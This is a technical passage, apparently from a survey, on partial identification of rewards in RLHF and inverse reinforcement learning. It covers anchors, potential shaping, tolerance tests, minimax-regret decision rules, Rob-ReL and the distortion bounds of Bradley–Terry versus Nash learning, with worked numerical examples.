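$$\hat w=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\;\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{w\cdot d_i>0\}.$$

The length of $w$ is fixed at 1 because choices of this kind reveal only the direction of the weights. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator applies the same rule to raters with different rewards.

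Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, makes a stronger assumption than Manski but a weaker one than Bradley and Terry:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=F\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $F$ is an unknown increasing curve that is the same for every comparison. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the choice probability depends on the two responses only through one number.

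The earlier example with accuracy and brevity shows the difference. Raters made three comparisons, and 73% of them chose the winner each time.

| Assumption about raters | What the three results reveal about the weights |
|---|---|
| The Bradley–Terry curve | Both weights equal 1 |
| One unknown, strictly increasing curve | The weights are equal and positive |
| The higher reward wins a majority | Both are positive, and brevity's weight is between half and twice accuracy's |

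With one curve for all comparisons, equal vote shares imply equal reward differences, which fixes the ratio of the weights. If the shares had differed, they would have shown only the order of the three differences. Under Manski's assumption, the 73% shows only which response is better, so the result is the same wedge as with error-free raters. But it allows raters to be right 51% of the time on one pair and 99% on another with the same reward gap. The assumption fails when most raters overlook a serious error.

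Without a formula for the reward, the single-index model needs at least three responses to some prompts. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the reward gap between A and C must be twice the gap between A and B. How often A beats C then shows the win rate that a doubled gap produces. Sufficiently varied comparisons identify the whole reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

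That is enough to train a policy if the developer slightly changes the objective, maximizing average reward under a limit on the KL divergence from the base policy instead of fixing the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two responses that the base policy gives equally often. If the reward gaps are 1 and 2 and the limit is 0.22, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. Gaps of 10 and 20 lead to the same policy. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the larger gaps would raise both probabilities above 99.9%.

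Kallus therefore identifies the best policy for a given budget, but not how much more reward it earns than the base policy. The result also requires that the comparisons cover the responses the base policy can give, and that the model being trained can represent the best policy.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Direct Preference Optimization, which assumes the logistic curve, performed well when that curve was correct and worse the more the true curve differed from it. A method that estimated the curve during training performed best throughout. But both methods assume a single curve, and there may not be one that fits if raters have different rewards or notice some kinds of difference more easily than others.

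### Wrong anchors that fit perfectly

An observer who chooses the wrong anchors gets no warning. Suppose someone watching the cup task assumes that leaving the cup and dropping it both have a reward of 0, since neither delivers it. The calculation then gives a reward of 3 for delivering the cup and −0.9 for picking it up. The observer would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes picking up cups, when the demonstrator actually dislikes dropping them.

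| Action | True reward | Leaving and dropping set to 0 | Average set to 0 in each state | Log of the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cup | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | −1.99 |
| Pick up the cup | 0 | −0.9 | 0.225 | −0.15 |
| Deliver the cup | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.05 |
| Drop the cup | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.05 |

All four rewards predict that the demonstrator picks up the cup 86% of the time and then delivers it 95% of the time, so more demonstrations of the same task would not expose the error.

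Rawat and Rust use the log-probability reward in the last column to show how little a perfect fit proves. It fits any behaviour that gives every action some probability, because it makes the value of every state zero and leaves the demonstrator no future to consider. But this reward equals

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,a]-V(s),$$

which mixes the true reward with the change in long-run value. Leaving the cup gets −1.99 because it gives up the chance to deliver it, not because leaving is unpleasant in itself.

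Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not rule out any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The disagreement is partly about what the reward is for. Kang and colleagues note that the choice of anchor and its value do not affect the fitted policy, so an arbitrary anchor is fine for a developer who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. But the anchor is a substantive claim if the developer interprets the learned rewards as what the demonstrator values, or uses them to predict behaviour in a new environment.

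Behaviour cannot refute the anchors because they fix only as many numbers as behaviour leaves undetermined. An assumption that fixes more numbers than that can be refuted. For example, an observer might assume that every action except delivering the cup has a reward of 0. The 95% delivery rate then implies that delivering is worth 3, and that reward implies that the demonstrator picks up the cup 94% of the time. The true rate is 86%, so enough demonstrations would refute the assumption. The claim that stated assumptions are testable is therefore weakest for anchors, which need support from another source, such as measured rewards.

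An observer without such evidence can assume a range instead. If leaving the cup is worth 0 and dropping it is worth between −1.5 and 0, then delivering it is worth between 1.5 and 3, and picking it up is worth between −0.9 and 0.45. Delivering it is worth 3 more than dropping it throughout this range.

### Choosing the simplest reward

When nobody knows any reward in advance, researchers often choose the simplest one that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks whose reward can change over time. They observe that there is generally no consensus on how to choose one reward from the identified set.

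Their first method minimises the number of times the reward changes. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then begins a new period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. Their second method minimises the number of underlying features that the rewards combine. This is a low-rank restriction, because the number of features is the rank of a matrix with one column of rewards for each time step. Exact search would be difficult, so they solve an easier approximation.

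Suppose someone has a 73% chance of choosing tea over coffee each morning for ten days. Under the softmax model, tea's reward is higher by 1 each morning, but adding the same constant to both rewards fits the choices equally well, and the constant can differ from day to day. Choosing the rewards that change on the fewest days reduces these ten free constants to one. If the person enjoys both drinks more at weekends, this method gives the wrong answer, and nobody could detect the mistake from the choices. Assuming that rewards rarely change is reasonable for some tasks, but it needs a reason specific to the task.

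Shehab and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Manski objects to using it to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. He knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he finds "simplicity" too vague to settle the choice. The economist Milton Friedman recommended simplicity as a criterion in 1953 but admitted that the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski replies that Friedman never explained why scientists have to choose one hypothesis when they could report each one's predictions.

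Richard Swinburne defends Occam's razor by treating it as a basic principle that simplicity is evidence of truth. Tom Sterkenburg justifies it using statistical learning theory, without assuming that the truth is simple. Learning theory gives good reasons to prefer simple models when data are limited, because complex models can fit accidents of the sample. But this argument applies to sampling error, and it gives no reason to prefer one observationally equivalent reward over another, since they predict new feedback of the same kind equally well. Swinburne's principle would apply to that choice but would not always settle it, because Armstrong and Mindermann found that a reward and its negative can be about equally simple once each is paired with a suitable planner.

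A better defence of strong assumptions is that nobody can act without extrapolating. Without an assumption such as the accuracy-and-brevity formula, the developer would have no basis for choosing between responses outside the support. The philosopher Kyle Stanford reports that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with".

This defence shows that a developer needs some assumptions about unseen responses, but not that they must leave only one reward. Manski makes assumptions too, and asks researchers to stop at those they can defend. Training needs a single objective, but that objective can combine several candidate rewards, for instance by averaging them. The developer then has to justify how to combine them, but does not have to claim that one of them is true.

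## The case that leftover ambiguity often does not change the best policy

If a developer uses a reward only to find a policy, ambiguity about the reward matters only when the candidate rewards lead to different policies. Rawat and Rust describe an application at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes. Route quality improved by 16–24%. A route planner can improve in this way even if many parameter settings fit the trips equally well.

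### The tolerance test

Skalse and colleagues turn this view into a test. Let $f(R)$ be the feedback that unlimited data would reveal if the true reward were $R$, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. The feedback is sufficient for that use if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

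Every change to the reward that leaves the feedback the same must also leave the result of the intended use the same. To check this, the developer lists the changes that would not affect the feedback and determines whether any of them would alter that result.

Ambiguity from potential shaping does not change the best policy if the developer trains the policy in the environment that the feedback came from. Shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Perfect demonstrations give less protection, because two rewards with the same optimal actions can have different second-best policies.

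Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback are sufficient for computing an optimal policy. The exception is error-free comparisons, because a ranking of outcomes does not settle choices that involve chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1.9, so their ranking is the same in both cases. One action always produces the middle outcome, worth 2. Another produces the best outcome 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time, so it is worth 1.8 under the first reward, which makes it the worse choice, and 41.1 under the second, which makes it the better one.

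The result also depends on the training objective. If a developer only wants the better of two responses, a ranking is enough. But with a fixed penalty weight $\beta$, the KL-penalised objective depends on the size of the reward gap. Error-free comparisons, which reveal only a ranking, therefore don't determine the best policy under standard training, even when outcomes involve no chance.

These favourable results for other kinds of feedback assume that the data cover everything the agent can do. Ambiguity about rewards outside the data's support is harmless only if the policy stays within the support or some further assumption limits the rewards outside it.

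### Rankings that hold for every candidate

The tolerance test covers every reward that could be true, so a developer can apply it before collecting any data. After the data are collected, only the rewards in the identified set matter, and the same decision may be best under all of them even if the feedback fails the tolerance test.

In *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, Kasy ranks one option above another only if it does better for every member of the identified set. This usually produces a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

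In the example with accuracy and brevity, error-free comparisons showed that brevity matters between half and twice as much as accuracy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be one response's advantages over another in accuracy and brevity. Unless both are zero, the response wins under every candidate reward exactly when

$$d_1+2d_2\ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2d_1+d_2\ge 0.$$

If one available response beats all the others under these conditions, the developer can choose it without learning the weights.

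Kasy applied the idea to Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned students to small or large classes, although some students switched. Kasy could not rank the alternative plans for class sizes using random assignment alone, but could rank some of them after adding monotonicity assumptions, such as that a smaller class never lowers a student's score. Smaller classes for everyone were an improvement even for a planner who cared only about the highest scores. Moving teachers to students who received free school lunches clearly raised the lowest scores, but its effect on the highest scores was ambiguous.

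### Predictions that survive unidentified payoffs

Economists often want to predict counterfactuals, meaning behaviour under changed conditions. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) call a counterfactual identified when every payoff function that fits the data predicts the same behaviour. This is the tolerance test with predicted behaviour as the intended use.

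In their numerical example, a firm pays 9 to enter a market and 5.5 in fixed costs for each further period, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. An analyst who sees only the firm's choices and operating profits cannot determine all three numbers. Setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero gives two other models that fit the firm's behaviour exactly. The table shows what each model predicts about entry when demand is low.

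| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

At the true entry cost of 9, the 10% subsidy equals the fixed subsidy of 0.9. All three models give the same result for the fixed subsidy. Their results for the percentage subsidy differ because it depends on the level of the entry cost, which the data do not identify. In the model with no scrap value, the entry cost is negative, so the percentage subsidy is actually a tax.

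Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that counterfactual behaviour is always identified when a change adds known amounts to payoffs, or removes an option without altering the results of the others. It is not identified when the change multiplies the payoffs of different actions by different factors, and usually not when it alters where actions lead. Even when behaviour is identified, welfare may not be. If every payoff doubles, all the models that fit the data predict the same behaviour but different gains for the firm.

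The distinction also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two models of US farmland. One set some costs to zero, and the other estimated them from land prices. The models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops.

### The constant for each prompt

The free constant for each prompt does not affect the result when a developer ranks responses to one prompt or trains a policy with the KL-penalised objective. It can affect the result when the developer compares scores across prompts or with a fixed threshold. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt score 0 and −1. A developer who selects responses scoring above 0.5 as training examples would keep only the first pair. Adding 3 to both scores for the second prompt fits the feedback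 equally well, but the developer would then keep all four responses. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives the same selection under both rewards.

Adjustments to the score raise the same problem. Suppose a long response scores 2, a short one scores 1, and the developer wants to discourage length. Subtracting 0.5 from the long response's score leaves it ahead whatever the constant is. Multiplying its score by 0.9 also leaves it ahead, 1.8 to 1. But if the constant is higher by 10, the scores start at 12 and 11, and the same multiplication lowers the long response to 10.8, so the short response wins.

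### When an action leads somewhere new

Potential shaping is harmless in a fixed environment but can be harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses once between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while $b$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to state Y. The agent then stays in that state forever and receives a reward of 0 in every period.

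If the reward is now shaped with a potential of 10 at Y and 0 elsewhere, action $b$ gives a reward of $0+0.9\times 10-0=9$, and each period in Y gives $0+0.9\times 10-10=-1$. The discounted rewards from staying in Y forever sum to $-0.9/(1-0.9)=-9$, which cancels the initial 9. The agent still prefers $a$, which has a return of 1, to $b$, which has a return of 0.

Then suppose the environment changes so that $b$ also leads to X.

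| Action | Return under the original reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, leading to X | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, leading to Y | 0 | 0 |
| $b$, redirected to X | 0 | 9 |

Action $a$ is still better under the original reward, but $b$ is now better under the shaped reward, by 9 to 1. The bonus of 9 had offset the later penalty for being in Y, and redirecting $b$ removes the penalty but leaves the bonus.

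This calculation assumes that the developer stores one reward for each state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the shaping formula gives 0 for taking $b$ and reaching X, so the agent correctly chooses $a$. But $b$ never led to X in the original environment, so the feedback does not determine the reward for that step, and the developer would need an assumption to justify using the formula there.

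Rewards that depend on the next state can fail in another way. Demonstrations do not show how an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes. If an action succeeds half the time, and its reward is $2+k$ for success and $2-k$ for failure, its expected reward is 2 whatever the value of $k$, so demonstrations cannot reveal $k$. If the success rate rises to 60% in a new environment, the expected reward becomes $2+0.2k$, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of an action's outcomes change, demonstrations in the old environment place no limit on its expected reward in the new one.

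This danger is limited for a chatbot that only writes text, because each word extends the text in the same way everywhere. An agent that runs commands is more exposed, since the same command can have different results on different computers.

### Learning rewards that transfer

More varied demonstrations can remove some of this ambiguity. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a demonstrator with softmax noise chooses $a$ 73% of the time in the original environment under either reward. After the change, it would still do so under the original reward, but would choose $a$ only 0.03% of the time under the shaped one. Watching the demonstrator in both environments therefore distinguishes the two rewards.

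Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how a learner should choose the environments when demonstrations are expensive. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is still weak. They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in a new environment $P$ is at most of order

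$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in which the available environments reveal the reward. The factor $d_\star$ also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and $B$ limits the size of the reward's weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, which is the difference between sampling error and a failure of identification.

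Villin and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, measuring the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments differed from each other unevenly, the loss was 0.24 after learning a reward from one environment, 0.20 after cycling through ten and 0.14 with the two-stage method. Skipping the first stage reduced the loss to 0.13, although the theoretical guarantee requires that stage. Copying the demonstrator's behaviour from a single environment gave a loss of 0.20, which was lower than the loss from learning a reward from one environment.

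In another test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes, and it often chose unsolvable ones. Every goal in these mazes was blocked, so the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. Without the first stage, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100 demonstrations. The tests used simulated demonstrators and at most 49 states, and the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

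*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) examines how errors in an estimated reward affect a policy in a new environment, after the developer has used an anchor to choose one reward. Its method estimates the reward and its long-run value in the new environment together, which prevents some of the errors in the initial reward estimate from carrying over. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with few demonstrations, the method cut the mean squared error in long-run values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. This supports the view that errors in a reward or value matter less than their effect on the policy. However, the method does not test the anchor, so it offers no protection if a wrong anchor leads to the wrong policy in the new environment.

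### What the test does not measure

The tolerance test gives a yes-or-no answer. It fails whenever two candidate rewards have different optimal policies, however much or little the agent would lose by following the wrong one. In the redirected example, the shaped reward makes the agent choose $b$, so it loses 1 under the original reward. If the reward for $a$ had been 0.001 or 8, the agent would have lost that amount instead. The test fails in all three cases.

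Economists face the same limitation when the data do not identify a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how far the data can still narrow the range of possible outcomes. A developer can likewise calculate how much a policy might lose under each reward that fits the feedback.

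## The case for keeping every candidate reward and guarding against the worst

A developer who cannot tell which reward in the identified set is true can still work out how each policy would do under every reward in the set. When these candidate rewards favour different policies, decision theorists have two main rules for choosing a policy without assigning probabilities to the candidates.

### Maximin and minimax regret

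Let $\mathcal R$ be the identified set, and let $V_r(\pi)$ be the average value of policy $\pi$ if the true reward is $r$. Maximin finds the lowest value that each policy could have and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;V_r(\pi).$$

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\Big].$$

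The quantity in brackets is the regret of $\pi$ under $r$, or how much worse $\pi$ does than the best policy if $r$ is true.

Suppose that two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, fit the feedback, and that the developer can give response A, B or C.

| Choice | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ | Lowest value | Regret under $r_1$ | Regret under $r_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
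| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| A 20% of the time, C 80% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin picks C, which is worth 5 whichever reward is true. Minimax regret chooses A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8, which cuts the largest regret from 5 to 4. No other mixture does better, because the average of the two regrets is 4 for A and C and 5 for B. Every mixture therefore has an average regret of at least 4, and its largest regret cannot be below its average.

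Manski favours minimax regret because regret measures how much the decision maker loses by not knowing the truth, while maximin depends only on each option's worst outcome. The difference is clearest when one candidate reward gives every option a low value. Suppose one option is worth 10 under $r_1$ and −10 under $r_2$, and another is worth 0 and −9.9. Maximin picks the second option, giving up a possible 10 to gain 0.1 in the bad case. Minimax regret picks the first option 99% of the time.

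Manski also argues that regret gives a reason to diversify. Always choosing one of two options avoids any loss if it is the better one but incurs the full loss if it is the worse one. Splitting the choice guarantees some loss but limits its size. If the value of A minus the value of B lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, the minimax-regret rule is to choose A with probability $U/(U-L)$. In the earlier example, where 20% of raters skipped a comparison, the reward gap lay between −0.08 and 0.75, so under this rule the developer would give A about 90% of the time. The largest possible regret is then about 0.07, compared with 0.08 for always giving A and 0.75 for always giving B.

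If no option is at least as good as the others under every candidate, Manski thinks a decision maker can claim only to have chosen reasonably, so he does not claim that minimax regret finds the optimal choice.

Adding a response that minimax regret never picks can change how often it picks the others. This matters for language models because they can give an enormous number of responses. Suppose the developer discovers a response D, worth −20 under $r_1$ and 12 under $r_2$. Minimax regret never picks D, but D raises the best value available under $r_2$ from 8 to 12. The rule now picks B 25% of the time and C 75%, and no longer picks A, while maximin still picks C.

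### A free constant and a free scale

Bradley–Terry comparisons identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so maximin is unusable on its own. Adding 10 to every value under $r_2$ does not change the feedback that $r_2$ predicts, but it makes A worth at least 10 under both rewards, so maximin switches from C to A. The identified set contains $r_2$ plus every possible constant, including arbitrarily negative ones, so the lowest value of every response is minus infinity and maximin cannot rank the responses.

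A developer can fix this by measuring values relative to a baseline, such as the average reward of the base policy. The constant then cancels, but the choice of baseline can determine which response maximin picks. With C as the baseline, A is worth 5 more under $r_1$ and 5 less under $r_2$, and maximin picks C. It likewise picks A when A is the baseline and B when B is. In each case, no mixture of the other responses is better than the baseline under both rewards, so keeping the baseline is the only way to avoid a possible loss.

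Regret can be calculated without a baseline, because the constant raises the values of the chosen response and the best response by the same amount and so cancels in their difference.

The minimax-regret choice depends on the scale of the rewards. If every value under $r_2$ triples, minimax regret gives B 29% of the time and C 71%, because mistakes under $r_2$ now lose three times as much reward. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by assumption, but error-free comparisons do not determine it. If the identified set contains every positive multiple of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the largest regret of every policy is infinite. Developers therefore have to bound the rewards, for example between 0 and 1, and that convention can affect which policy they choose.

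### Choosing from a finite sample

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the identified set exactly. With a finite sample, a decision rule turns the data into a choice, and its expected regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the loss from doing so. A 5% chance of losing 10 therefore counts the same as a 50% chance of losing 1. Manski regards this as an advantage over conventional significance tests, which fix the probability of one type of error at 5% regardless of how large the loss would be.

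In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) examine how maximin, minimax regret and a weaker criterion called admissibility perform in these problems. In a simple version of their main example, a planner must decide whether to adopt a new treatment. A study in a neighbouring country provides a normally distributed estimate of the treatment's effect there, with a standard error of 1. The planner assumes that the effect at home differs from the effect abroad by at most $k$. If $k=2$ and the effect abroad is 1, the effect at home could be anything from −1 to 3, so even an infinitely large study abroad would not show whether the treatment helps at home.

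A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. When the effect is point identified, a rule is admissible only if it adopts the treatment exactly when the estimate exceeds some cutoff. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification every rule is admissible, even one that adopts the treatment only when the estimate is negative.

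To see why, suppose another rule did at least as well in every situation. Whenever the effect abroad is between −2 and 2, the effect at home could be positive or negative. If the other rule adopted the treatment more often than the first, it would do worse when the effect at home is negative, and if it adopted less often, it would do worse when that effect is positive. The two rules must therefore adopt equally often for every effect abroad in that range. With normally distributed estimates, only identical rules can do this.

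Maximin does not help either. In this example, keeping the existing treatment has a known value of zero and the new one could do harm, so the maximin rule is never to adopt the new one, whatever the estimate. Leonard Savage criticised maximin for this kind of behaviour in 1951.

Minimax regret does use the data. If $k$ is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the only optimal rule is to adopt the treatment when the estimate is positive. If $k$ is larger, that rule is no longer optimal, and infinitely many others are. Under mild conditions, every optimal rule that uses the estimate in the natural way, so that a higher estimate never makes adoption less likely, chooses at random for some estimates.

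With $k=2$, the probability of adoption in one solution rises in a straight line from 0 at an estimate of −1.88 to 1 at an estimate of 1.88. In another, it rises along a cumulative normal curve. Both have a largest expected regret of 1, but at an estimate of 2 the straight-line rule always adopts the treatment, while the other adopts it 95% of the time. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the straight-line rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, which matters to planners who dislike deciding by lottery. This matters less for language models, which already generate text by random sampling.

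Randomising helps most when the identified set is wide. When $k=2$, following the sign of the estimate has a maximum expected regret of about 1.05, barely above the optimum of 1. When $k=5$, its maximum expected regret is 3.37, compared with an optimum of 2.5.

These results build on *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023), which derived an exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of choices between two options. The rule depends on a weighted sum of the observations and randomises only when the identified set is wide compared with the sampling error. Yata applied it to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in the 132 villages with the highest scores. By this rule, the programme should not expand to the next 20% of villages, because new schools there would not be cost-effective under a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly the benefits change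 with a village's score.

### Choosing robustly among learned rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate how much a developer could lose, which Skalse and colleagues' tolerance test does not measure. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. If a rater with error-free judgement prefers one trajectory to another, the reward must give the preferred trajectory at least as high a return. If a demonstrator is known to come within 0.1 of the best possible return, the reward must be one under which they do. Some constraints are more unusual, such as one step being worth 80% of the return of a whole trajectory. The identified set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

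The intended use of the reward enters as a loss function $\mathcal L(r,x)$, which gives the cost of choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. If $x$ is a policy for a new environment, the loss is its regret there. If $x$ is an estimate of how much better one policy is than another, the loss is the size of the error. Lazzati and Metelli choose the $x$ that solves

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathcal L(r,x).$$

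For choosing a policy, this is exactly minimax regret. The usual practice is instead to pick an arbitrary reward from the identified set and act as if it were true, which doesn't show how large the loss could be.

They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use. The same feedback can have low uninformativeness for one use and high for another. If it is too high, the developer must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

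A developer can also use the method to choose a reward, with the distance from the true reward as the loss. The chosen reward may lie outside the identified set. For example, if the feedback allows only 0 or 2 as an action's reward, the robust estimate is 1.

No single algorithm solves every problem of this kind. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in average return between two policies. It can use demonstrations that are optimal to within a stated margin, as well as error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies. Rob-ReL first uses recorded trajectories to estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the feedback includes demonstrations, it also explores the environment to learn where actions lead.

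The difference in average return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the constraints define a convex set. Rob-ReL searches this set for the smallest difference $m$ and the largest difference $M$. In each search, it repeatedly adjusts the rewards to lower or raise the difference and increases the penalty on any constraint that the rewards violate. It reports

$$\hat x=\frac{M+m}{2}\qquad\text{with a worst-case error of}\qquad\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

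This is the same midpoint that Dominitz and Manski recommend to pollsters. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Their proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. This assumption excludes demonstrators known to be exactly optimal, because no policy can outperform the best one under any reward.

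They illustrate the method with a simulated three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles. A person called Alice values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner does not know these values and has to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. It receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons.

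These six pieces of feedback imply that the difference lies between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates it as 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. A learner that used an arbitrary reward from the identified set could be off by as much as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39, so Rob-ReL's estimate is off by 0.19.

The interval includes zero, so the feedback does not show which policy Alice prefers. If the learner had to choose using minimax regret, it would steer right with probability 0.62, which would limit its regret to about 0.39. The experiment used the exact behaviour of the policies and the environment, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from partial identification. The experiment is also very small, with only three unknown rewards. A reward model with thousands of weights would be a much harder test.

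### Raters with different rewards

When raters disagree, each candidate is a profile that lists every rater's reward. Pooled votes do not reveal which response has the highest average reward, but a developer can ask how much average reward a policy might give up. Halpern and colleagues express this as distortion:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\pi)=\sup_{\mathbf r\in\mathcal R(P)}\frac{\max_{\pi'}W_{\mathbf r}(\pi')}{W_{\mathbf r}(\pi)}.$$

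Here $\mathcal R(P)$ contains every profile of rewards between 0 and 1 that is consistent with the vote shares $P$, and $W_{\mathbf r}$ is the average reward across raters. A distortion of 5 means the policy might achieve only a fifth of the best possible average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive bounds for raters who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. A rater's log-odds of preferring one response are $\eta$ times the reward difference, so a large $\eta$ means that raters with strong preferences rarely choose against them. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

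$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. The bound is 1.08 for $\eta=1$, 2.5 for $\eta=5$ and 5 for $\eta=10$.

The proof constructs a population whose best response can't be identified from its votes. With $\eta=10$, suppose 9% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. A's average reward is about 0.091, while every other response averages about 0.018. The developer knows that some response may be five times as good as the rest but cannot tell which.

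Standard RLHF does not reach this bound. Without a limit on departures from the base policy, it gives the response that wins most often against a randomly drawn alternative. As $\eta$ grows, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same statistical model to its votes, so the language model at the top of its leaderboard could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

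A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, and it does so without fitting a reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a policy always exists, though it may have to mix several responses. Mixing is needed, for example, when one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, because every response then loses to some other.

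The proof of the guarantee is short. If a rater values two responses at $u$ and $u'$, the chance of preferring the first satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-u')\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,u'.$$

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over raters and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average reward, so the left-hand side is not negative on average. The best average reward is therefore at most $\frac{\eta}{4}\big/\big(\sigma(\eta)-\frac12\big)$ times that of the Nash policy, a factor that equals the lower bound above.

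The gap between the methods widens when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the base policy.

| Method | Worst-case distortion without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward learning | Between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ | At least exponential in $\eta$, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

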